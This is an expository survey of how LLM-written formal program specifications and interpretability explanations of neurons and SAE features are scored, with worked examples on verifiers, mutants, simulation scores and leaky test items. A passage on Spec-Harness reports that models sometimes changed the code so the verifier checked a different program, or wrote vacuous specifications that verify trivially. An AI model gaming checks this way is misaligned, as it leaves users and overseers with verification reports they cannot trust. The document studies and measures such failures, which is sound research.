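Language models now often take Daikon's place in this arrangement. A model reads the code and can write any property that the specification language can express, so it does not depend on templates. A verifier then translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and hands them to a solver, which tries to prove that the program meets the specification on every input the precondition allows. (Solvers of this kind can also compare two whole programs.)

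The number of times a loop will run is not known when the solver checks the program, so the model also writes a loop invariant. This is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, and that implies the postcondition once the loop ends. For the program that adds up a list, the invariant could be that after i passes the running total equals the sum of the first i numbers. When i reaches the length of the list, the total is the sum of the whole list.

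In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in parallel to generate these annotations for 110 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After each failure, the models received the verifier's error messages. They succeeded on about half the programs at the first attempt and on 98.2% within eight rounds of repair. However, the programs came with comments and tests, which legacy code often lacks.

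The tests also exposed weak postconditions, because Dafny checked the expected results against the preconditions and postconditions alone. One postcondition for a search method required only that, if the returned position was within the list, the item there was the right one. A returned position of 50 in a list of four items would satisfy it, so Dafny could not use it to prove that the search returns the expected position. Without such tests, the verifier would have accepted this postcondition.

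### What a verifier accepts

A verifier checks that the specification allows everything the program does, but not whether it also allows things the program never does. The postcondition `ensures true` allows any result, so a verifier accepts it for every program.

Such vacuous specifications are common. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, collected 14,936 Java method specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by six language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original method with nothing added. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had checked a different program.

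A specification can also be vacuous because of its precondition. Houdini, an older tool, fills in templates and removes whatever the verifier refutes. It had the highest acceptance rate of the methods Misu and colleagues compared, at 94% on one of the two benchmarks. But a verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted each other. In 91% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, which left the verifier nothing to check.

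A milder version of this would make a verifier accept the false fee rule. With the precondition `BALANCE <= 999`, the postcondition that only balances below 500 are charged the fee becomes true. But the specification would not cover a balance of 1,250, which is the case that matters.

### Rejecting faulty programs

One way to measure completeness is to make mutants, copies of the program with one small error each, and count how many of them violate the specification. A specification that a mutant violates is said to kill it. The table applies five specifications to four mutants of the fee routine:

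| Specification | `<` becomes `<=` | 12 becomes 13 | `<` becomes `>=` | Short field gets a fourth digit | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | no | no | no | no | 0 of 4 |
| The fee is 0 or 12 | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 4 |
| Every balance below 500 pays 12 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| The false rule, limited to balances up to 999 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| The complete rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |

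The ranking is sensible, but it depends on the choice of mutants. Without the widened field, the limited rule would score as well as the complete one.

Misu and colleagues show what else can go wrong with a specification that a model wrote for changeCase, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification has two faults:

- **The postcondition is too weak.** It requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would be allowed. For all other characters it allows any result.
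- **The precondition is too strong.** It excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

An existing measure, the completeness rate, counts the mutants for which verification fails. With 33 mutants of changeCase, it gives these results:

| Specification | Mutants counted as killed | Completeness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 3 | 0.09 |
| Written by the model | 12 | 0.36 |
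| Exact | 31 | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but the numbers are hard to use. Nothing can violate the empty specification, so it should score 0. It scores 0.09 because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in the mutated code, and the rate counts every failure as a kill. The exact specification can't reach 1 because two of the mutants behave the same as the original. Most importantly, a score of 0.36 doesn't show that one clause needs strengthening and the other weakening. If the model removes the bad precondition, which fixes half the problem, the rate rises only to 0.39, and even that gain comes from the range check.

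### Separating the two clauses

Spec-Harness replaces the single rate with four scores. It leaves the method's code out entirely and tests the specification on particular inputs and outputs:

| Score | What the specification has to do | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Accept real inputs with their real outputs | The postcondition is wrong |
| Postcondition completeness | Reject real inputs with altered outputs | The postcondition is too weak |
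| Precondition correctness | Accept inputs that the method can handle | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | Reject inputs on which the method fails | The precondition is too weak |

For each test, the tool uses the verifier to attempt two proofs, one that the specification accepts the values and one that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the tool does not count the test, so that a verifier's failure is not treated as a kill.

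Write ψ(x) for the precondition on input x and φ(x, y) for the postcondition on input x and output y. Both postcondition scores test the formula

ψ(x) ⇒ φ(x, y),

which is true whenever the precondition excludes x. The postcondition is therefore never marked wrong for an input that the precondition rules out. Completeness is the share of altered pairs, among those the verifier could decide, for which it proves the formula false.

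In changeCase, the postcondition correctly accepts the output "A" for the input "a". It also accepts the altered output "B", which lowers its completeness score. The precondition rejects the input "+" although the method handles it, which lowers the precondition's correctness score. The method never fails on any character, so the fourth score, the precondition's completeness, does not apply. A model can use these scores to choose which clause to change and whether to tighten or loosen it.

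Among the 14,936 accepted specifications, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 for postcondition correctness and 40.1% for postcondition completeness. Only 35.6% did so for both.

The scores also have weaknesses. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications, and the tool's classification at the 0.75 threshold matched theirs for 67. For the 55 specifications where the older completeness rate could be calculated, it correlated better with the students' completeness ratings than the new score did (0.72 against 0.45). The older rate may therefore be better for ranking specifications that already verify, even though a postcondition actually rejected the mutant in only 27% of the kills it counted.

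Altering outputs also works badly when a routine has few possible results, as Misu and colleagues acknowledge. For whole numbers, the tool tries values such as one or two higher, one or two lower, and zero. If the real fee is 12, the postcondition "the fee is 0 or 12" rejects 10, 11, 13 and 14, and the only altered value it accepts is 0. If the real fee is 0, it rejects every altered value. This postcondition would score at least 0.8, although it killed only one of the four mutants of the program.

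### How well models write specifications

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests models on 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. It checks postconditions by running the code rather than by proof. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it is correct and also detects every mutant (an altered version of the method). Each method has about 24 mutants, some produced by fixed rules and the rest by a language model. The benchmark keeps only mutants that fail the project's tests, which removes any that behave like the original.

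The results below are for a single attempt, averaged over both languages and over three settings in which the model saw the code, its comments or both:

| Model | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% |

Claude's specifications were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often, so a ranking by correctness alone would favour the model whose specifications rule out less. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some of the difficulty also came from the notation. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% contained misuses of the specification language. A short guide to the language's grammar raised Claude's correctness to 81.4%, but its completeness only to 28.3%.

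Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had failed to kill a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the method's return value too loosely. They covered special cases, types or rough ranges but didn't specify the main calculation, much like "the fee is 0 or 12". Given only the code, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines but only 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more. Legacy programs are often much longer than 40 lines.

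Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used proofs to test specifications written by six models. The models specified 164 short Python problems in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. For each problem, a model then had to prove that the specification accepted hundreds of correct input-output pairs. Ten wrong pairs, taken from altered versions of the program, tested whether it accepted too much. The share of specifications that passed every test ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These results show how hard it is to tell a bad specification from a weak prover, since a correct specification also fails if the model can't complete the proof.

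These scores are low, but so is the human baseline. Experts had written and reviewed a specification for each problem, and only 30.49% of those passed the tests on correct pairs with Gemini as the prover. Gemini's own specifications therefore came close to the highest score that the experts' specifications could achieve under this test. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a proof may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

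The same asymmetry weakens the test on wrong pairs. Every specification that accepted all the correct pairs also passed this test, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such specifications are usually precise. But a wrong pair counted against a specification only if the model detected that the specification accepted it and then proved it, so a specification that was too loose could pass because the model did not detect the problem.

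### Feeding the measurement back

A measure of completeness can also help a model improve its specifications. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, built this into a loop for C programs:

1. The tool splits the program into segments and orders them so that each comes after the segments it depends on.
2. A model writes a specification for a segment, and a verifier returns the parts it cannot prove for repair.
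3. The tool creates mutants of the segment and discards those that compile to the same machine code as the original.
4. If the specification kills fewer than 75% of the mutants, the model sees a survivor and has to write a property that separates it from the original. The new property goes back through the verifier.

On 50 programs with specifications written by hand, 96.68% of SpecSyn's statements were correct, and they covered 75.91% of the human ones. The coding agent Codex, using the same GPT-5 model and verifier, reached 87.90% and 68.05%. To test whether the specifications were strong enough to be useful, Ma and colleagues tried to prove 1,421 properties of real and benchmark programs from them. SpecSyn's specifications were enough to prove 1,022 and Codex's were enough for 883. This test is more convincing than a count of killed mutants because it measures what someone could do with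 the specification. SpecSyn took nearly two hours and 350 verifier calls per file.

The mutants' contribution to this success is less clear. Without the refinement stage, coverage fell to 63.25%, but the share of correct statements also fell, to 85.29%. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of repair after failed proofs. SpecSyn also counts a mutant as dead whenever the verifier cannot prove the specification for it, the flaw that gave an empty specification a score of 0.09 on changeCase.

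*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal to train models. The method runs a program on various inputs, changes the outputs, and rewards specifications for rejecting the resulting input-output pairs, which the program could not produce. The paper's example is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every item. A stronger one covers all lists and also requires the result to be an item in the list, unless the list is empty.

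| List | Real result | Altered result | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

A verifier accepts both specifications. The reward separates them:

r = 0.05 (readable output) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of altered pairs rejected).

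A specification can score points at a stage only if it passed the previous one. The weak specification scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625, and the stronger one scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875. Vacuous specifications, such as `ensures true`, score zero.

On 232 unseen Dafny programs, training raised the largest, 7-billion-parameter model's rejection rate from 18.15% to 24.30%. The share of its attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues explain that a verifier checks each method using only the specifications of the methods it calls, so a weak specification for one method can make the proof of another fail. They also trained a smaller model without the reward for verifying. Its specifications rejected more altered pairs than those of any other version of that model, but fewer of them verified than before training. A false specification can reject wrong outputs very well,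 so a completeness score means little without a check of correctness.

Existing coding agents can use such feedback without retraining. Misu and colleagues let Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, see the four Spec-Harness scores while it worked. On tests it had not seen, the share of methods with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first, but its gain on the second was not statistically significant. Claude Code also submitted more specifications that failed to verify, since stronger claims are harder to prove.

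### Tests, mutants and bugs

When correctness is judged by running the program, the check can detect only the errors that the test inputs expose. Suppose a test suite for the fee routine contains only the balances 400, 499, 500 and 700. These tests execute every line. The false postcondition, that only balances below 500 pay the fee, holds on all four, so PostcondBench's method would classify it as correct. The postcondition would also kill the three mutants that change the comparison or the fee. The benchmark would discard the mutant with the wider field because it passes all four tests, so the false postcondition would be rated complete as well as correct.

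Zhang and Zhai try to reduce this risk by requiring tests that execute at least 90% of a method's lines, though they note that high coverage doesn't guarantee good tests. To check how much the choice of mutants matters, they also removed half of those written by the language model, which changed the average completeness score by less than 4%. The score is therefore stable for the kinds of mutants they generate, but it may not be stable for other kinds of errors, such as a change in a field's width.

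A verifier covers every input, so it does not need tests, but it does need an accurate model of the language's arithmetic. The verifier in the Spec-Harness experiments ignored overflow, which occurs when a number is too big for its storage. A COBOL verifier that also ignored overflow would treat SHORT-BAL as equal to BALANCE and accept the false fee rule.

Even a perfect specification of this kind describes the program as it is, bugs included. Huang and colleagues say that they measure how tightly a specification fits the code and do not try to infer intentions that the code does not contain. The complete fee rule gets credit for killing the mutant with the wider field, even though that mutant may be the correction the bank needs.

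A mined specification can still help someone find a bug if they compare it with what they expected. Ernst and colleagues gave Daikon's output to two programmers who were extending an undocumented text-replacement program. The programmers believed that one variable was always smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that the program had written past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed this bug, although the program came with 5,542 test cases.

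## Predicting a neuron's activity from its explanation

An explanation such as "fires on 'stop'" can be tested even though no verifier accepts it as a specification. A language model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. A better explanation should lead to more accurate predictions. Most published scores for explanations of neurons and features are based on this idea.

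### Explain, simulate and score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who supplied the "stop" example, introduced the procedure in 2023. It has three steps:

1. **Explain.** The explainer sees the texts on which a neuron is most active, along with the activations, and writes a short explanation.
2. **Simulate.** Another model, the simulator, gets the explanation and some further texts without their activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token (a word or part of a word).
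3. **Score.** A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all the tokens.

If a_i is the real activation of token i, p_i the predicted one, and ā and p̄ their averages, the simulation score is

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(p_i − p̄)² ).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

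Take three short texts: "I don't stop", "the bus stop" and "it won't stop now". Suppose that the feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and 0 on the other eight words. A simulator that follows each explanation literally would predict:

| Word | Real activation | Explanation: "stop" | Explanation: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
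| "stop" after "bus" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "stop" after "won't" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the broad explanation, the average activation is 2 and the average prediction is 3. The numerator is 140 and the two sums of squares are 160 and 210, so r = 140/√(160 × 210) = 0.76. The narrow explanation scores 0.67. Without the text about the bus, the broad explanation would score 1. Like the balance of 1,250 in the test of the fee rule, that text reveals the explanation's error, but somebody has to think of including it. OpenAI's test sets contained five of the neuron's most activating texts and five random ones, which would rarely include a bus stop.

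OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. About 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and got a mean of 0.16 and a median of 0.10.

More recently, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher average scores, between 0.39 and 0.66, for neurons in selected layers of three open models. The method first splits a neuron's behaviour into meanings, two to five on average, and writes an explanation for each. Each explanation is tested only on texts that belong to its own meaning, so the scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. The method also shows the explainer its past scores and lets it revise, which raised the averages by 0.05 to 0.10, though such revision helps only to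 the extent that the score is sound.

### Detection, token-marking and ranking

Simulation is expensive because it requires a number for every token. EleutherAI also uses two cheaper tests, detection and token-marking, which interpretability papers call fuzzing. For 100,000 features, Chen cites estimates of $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection. In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and a mixture of texts, and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. In token-marking, some words in each text are marked, and the scorer answers whether they fit the explanation. In texts that activate the feature, the marked words are the ones where it fires. In the other texts, a program chooses which words to mark. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

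Token-marking can catch an explanation that identifies the right topic but the wrong words. "Refusals to quit" would score well in detection, because texts with "won't stop" contain such refusals. But a scorer using this explanation might look for marks on "won't" and reject a text in which only "stop" is marked. Neither test would reliably catch the overly broad explanation "fires on 'stop'". The non-activating texts are usually random, so few contain the word, and a scorer that just looks for "stop" would sort nearly all the texts correctly.

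*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts would probably contain neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score, because the scorer would answer "does not fire" every time and be right. If the scorer instead predicts strength on a fixed scale, one unusually large activation can set the top of the scale and push nearly all the others into the lowest band, where the test can't distinguish them.

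Their alternative is a ranking test. Each question presents three texts, one each from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the feature's activations. The scorer ranks them by activation using only the explanation. The score is the share of questions with the whole order right, which would average one in six for random guessing.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on 80 synthetic features, pairing each correct explanation with one that swapped strong and moderate activations. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. Predicting strength in bands did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring, including token-marking, did so for at most 22. The swap didn't change which texts activate the feature, so yes-or-no tests were unlikely to detect it. The comparison doesn't show how well the methods detect other kinds of errors.

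The ranking test also showed that explanations are slightly worse for the features that contribute most to an SAE's total activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, the scorer ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most, and 64.1% for the rest. A few features account for a large share of the total activation, but an ordinary average counts every feature equally, so it gives too little weight to these weaker explanations.

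### FADE's four measures

All these tests measure how well the explanation predicts activations. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score doesn't show the reason for a mismatch, and they measure four things separately.

**Clarity** tests whether someone could use the explanation to activate the feature. A model writes new texts that fit the explanation, and the program compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. The score is

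G = |2 × P(a_c > a_n) − 1|,

where P(a_c > a_n) is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. In one of the paper's examples, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but its explanation is just "belt". Texts written from that explanation would mostly be about clothing and would not activate the feature, so clarity is low.

**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural texts. A model rates texts from different activation levels by whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the program discards those rated partly present. The "belt" explanation does well because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word.

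**Purity** uses the same ratings but measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept. The program ranks the texts from strongest activation to weakest. At each text with the concept, it calculates the precision, which is the share of texts up to that point that have the concept. Purity is the average of these values, known as average precision.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose 10 texts out of 1,000 contain the concept, but 10 unrelated texts activate the feature even more strongly. Each text with the concept still activates it more strongly than 980 of the 990 texts without the concept, so responsiveness is 0.98. But the first text with the concept ranks eleventh, with a precision of 1/11, and the last ranks twentieth, with a precision of 1/2. Purity is only 0.33. Low purity can therefore reveal a second meaning that the explanation leaves out, even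 when responsiveness is high.

**Faithfulness** has a narrower sense in FADE than elsewhere in this reference. It measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. If R₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max the highest share at any other setting, then

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if that is negative.

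If the concept appears in 5% of outputs at zero and 24% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.2. The measure misses features that suppress a concept, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not check that the altered outputs still make sense.

The table gives averages for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with explanations from the same explainer:

| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
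| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

SAE features are purer than neurons but harder to describe precisely. Faithfulness is low for both. The highest faithfulness score, 0.29, came from a method that describes a feature by the words it makes more likely and ignores what activates it. This method also had the lowest clarity of the four methods compared. Conversely, Chen cites earlier work in which explanations with high simulation scores did not capture a neuron's causal role.

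Puri and colleagues also examined a set of neuron explanations from an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. The highest-scoring tenth were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Selecting explanations by simulation score therefore did not help remove neurons with several meanings.

### Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

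Researchers use these scores to compare SAEs, often across papers. That works only if a feature's score stays about the same when someone repeats the test with slightly different choices. At ETH Zürich, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for simulation, detection, token-marking and purity. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied one choice at a time:

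- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub.
- **Random draw:** five different samples of ten texts from the feature's 100 most activating ones.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the differences between repeated scores of one feature:

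ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when repeated scores of one feature differ at least as much as scores of different features.

| Choice varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Token-marking | Purity |
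|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

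Simulation and detection scores barely change when a model rewords the explanation, although the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases. The scores change a great deal with the corpus and the random draw. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18.

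Van der Ben and colleagues call token-marking unreliable under every condition, but its low ICC may be due to the small differences between features. Average token-marking scores were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely above guessing, and varied little from one feature to another. When σ²_between is that small, even minor fluctuations produce a low ICC. The result shows that token-marking could not separate features in this set-up, but it might be different if the scorer did better.

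The random draws also need a closer look. These are the average scores over all features in each draw:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

If each feature's texts had been sampled independently, random variation would mostly cancel out in an average over more than 150 features. But the averages differ greatly between draws, and by almost the same amounts in two unrelated models, so something must have shifted the scores of all the features in a draw together. For example, a fixed random seed could have picked texts of the same ranks in the same order for every feature. Part of the instability under random draws is therefore probably a side effect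 of the procedure rather than ordinary sampling noise.

A shift shared by all features is only part of the explanation, because it would leave their order unchanged, and the order also changed between draws. When van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten features with the best simulation scores in each draw, the lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would. Picking the best-explained features for further study from a single draw could therefore produce an arbitrary selection.

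### Pipeline choices and differences between SAEs

The same averages show why pipeline choices can hide the differences between SAEs. On Pythia, with everything else fixed, the best of three types of SAE had an average simulation score of 0.76 and the worst 0.60. Changing the corpus made nearly as much difference, moving the average for a single SAE from 0.71 to 0.57, and changing the draw moved it from 0.52 to −0.12. If two papers test different SAEs on different samples, a gap of 0.15 between their scores could come entirely from the samples.

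Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores each choice accounts for. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. The type of SAE had its largest share, 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. (The paper's text gives slightly different percentages from its table of results.) These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The corpora ranged from web pages to source code, while the three types of SAE were fairly similar, so a study with one very bad SAE would have found a larger share for the type of SAE. The differences between SAEs were also inconsistent, as the pair that differed most on simulation was almost identical on token-marking.

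Some of the variation between corpora is not error. A feature for programming syntax has little to respond to in an encyclopedia, so a test on Wikipedia may correctly find that it does nothing coherent. One Pythia feature got the explanation "specific bacterial species" on the Pile and an explanation about computer viruses on GitHub. Both scored well, at 0.87 and 0.79, which suggests that the feature represents a broader idea of infection and that each corpus showed the explainer only part of it. Changing the corpus can therefore reveal that an explanation is incomplete, much as testing a new range of balances would for the fee rule.

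But this cannot account for everything, because the Pile and C4 both consist largely of general text, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the lists of the ten best features from the two datasets still overlapped no more than expected by chance. They recommend that researchers repeat the scoring on several random draws and report the ICC before comparing SAEs.

### Test items that give the answer away

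A study that varies the pipeline can find only flaws that differ between versions. A flaw that every version shares leaves the scores stable, so the study misses it. To look for shared flaws in how programs build the test items, Chen checked how well a simple rule can score without reading the explanation or the text.

The main case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored token-marking runs. Each run has 20 snippets that activate the feature and 5 that don't. The software places the marks as follows:

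1. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest.
2. It counts the tokens in each activating snippet with any activation at all, averages these counts and rounds up to get a number n.
3. In each non-activating snippet, it marks n tokens.

The first step applies a threshold but the second does not, so non-activating snippets tend to get more marks. Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 10 on "stop" and weak activations of 2 and 1 on the next two words. An activating snippet then has one mark, on "stop", but a non-activating snippet has three. In the stored runs, activating snippets averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating snippets averaged 3.6.

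A rule that answers "yes" unless a snippet has exactly n marks is therefore almost always right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of snippet, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

The comparison slightly favors the rule, because Chen gave it the value of n, which a scorer would not know. A version that estimates n as the largest number of marks in the run scored 0.905. Chen had found this version after looking at the data, so he fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, the same version was not clearly better than the scorers. Neuronpedia stores the models' answers but not the marks, so all these figures depend on marks that Chen rebuilt from the software. The rebuilt runs matched the stored order of the snippets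 in every case, which is good evidence that he rebuilt them correctly.

EleutherAI's current software has a different flaw. It always marks the token at position 24 in non-activating texts, while only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that uses only this position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of the method.

Simulation tests leak information too. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token snippets around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation is on the middle token in 91% of activating snippets. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.73, again without any explanation.

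OpenAI's test sets have a subtler problem, because they mix highly activating texts with random ones. A simulator can score well by recognising which texts are the activating ones, even if it has no idea which words matter. Chen separates the two skills with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that assigns every word its text's average activation scores exactly η. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved. Nobody could use this predictor in practice, since it needs the real activations. But OpenAI's files list the five most activating texts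 first, and predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see that order, and recognising the right texts is a legitimate use of an explanation that names their topic. The comparison shows only that a predictor can score 0.160 on these texts without any information about which words activate the neuron.

### Shuffled explanations

The natural remedy is to compare a scorer with the best explanation-free baseline on the same items, and then to give it the wrong explanation and see whether its score collapses. Chen combines the two into a condition. If B is the best score of any rule in a list fixed beforehand, a score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

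score with the real explanation > B, and
score with a shuffled explanation ≤ B,

where a shuffled explanation is one that belongs to another feature.

The second part is necessary because the rules depend only on how an item was built, while a scorer also reads the text and may be able to guess which words are likely to activate some feature, regardless of the explanation. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature in Neuronpedia's snippets. It scored 0.526 with the explanations, and the same model trained without them scored 0.438, or 83% as much.

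To meet the condition, Chen built new test items for 49 features from ordinary web text. Each item was a window of up to 64 tokens, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The table compares scorers with explanation-free rules on several sets of items:

| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Model with the real explanation |
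|---|---|---|---|
| Token-marking, GPT-2 | Count the marks, given n | 0.969 | 0.838 (stored scorers) |
| Token-marking, Gemma | Count the marks, given n | 0.981 | 0.794 (stored scorers) |
| Simulation, Neuronpedia snippets | Predict the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons | Predict the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |
| Simulation, natural text | Predict the best single position | 0.015 | 0.331 (Jev) |

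Only the last row meets the first part of the condition. It also meets the second, because Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with shuffled explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019 on the same texts, so the result does not depend on one commercial product. With unshuffled explanations, Jev also scored higher than a predictor that knows each text's average activation, which averaged 0.166, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Most of Jev's score came from picking out the right words within a text.

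The same control would work for Documentary, the tool that regenerates Python functions from their descriptions. A researcher could give the model another function's description and see whether it still succeeds.

### Levels and orderings

If a rule beats the scorers, the items leak the answer, but the scorers may not have used the leak. Chen checked this for the two models behind nearly all of the stored GPT-2 runs. Neither model's answers followed the number of marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers may have followed the marks' position, since it accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama 3.1 70B showed no clear sign of this.

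He then removed the leak by giving each non-activating snippet the marks of an activating one. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama scored 0.861 in a new run on the original items, and its score on the repaired items differed by only 0.001. Llama therefore easily passes the first part of the condition on the repaired items, but testing the second part would still require a run with shuffled explanations. The stored scores may have been about right, at least for this model, but nobody could have known that from the scores alone.

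Jev's score drops from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets to 0.331 on natural text because the natural texts are longer, not because the leak is gone. When Chen varied text length and the position of the peak separately, shorter texts raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak slightly lowered it. An explanation with a simulation score of 0.33 on 64-token windows can therefore be as good as one that scores 0.48 on 17-token snippets.

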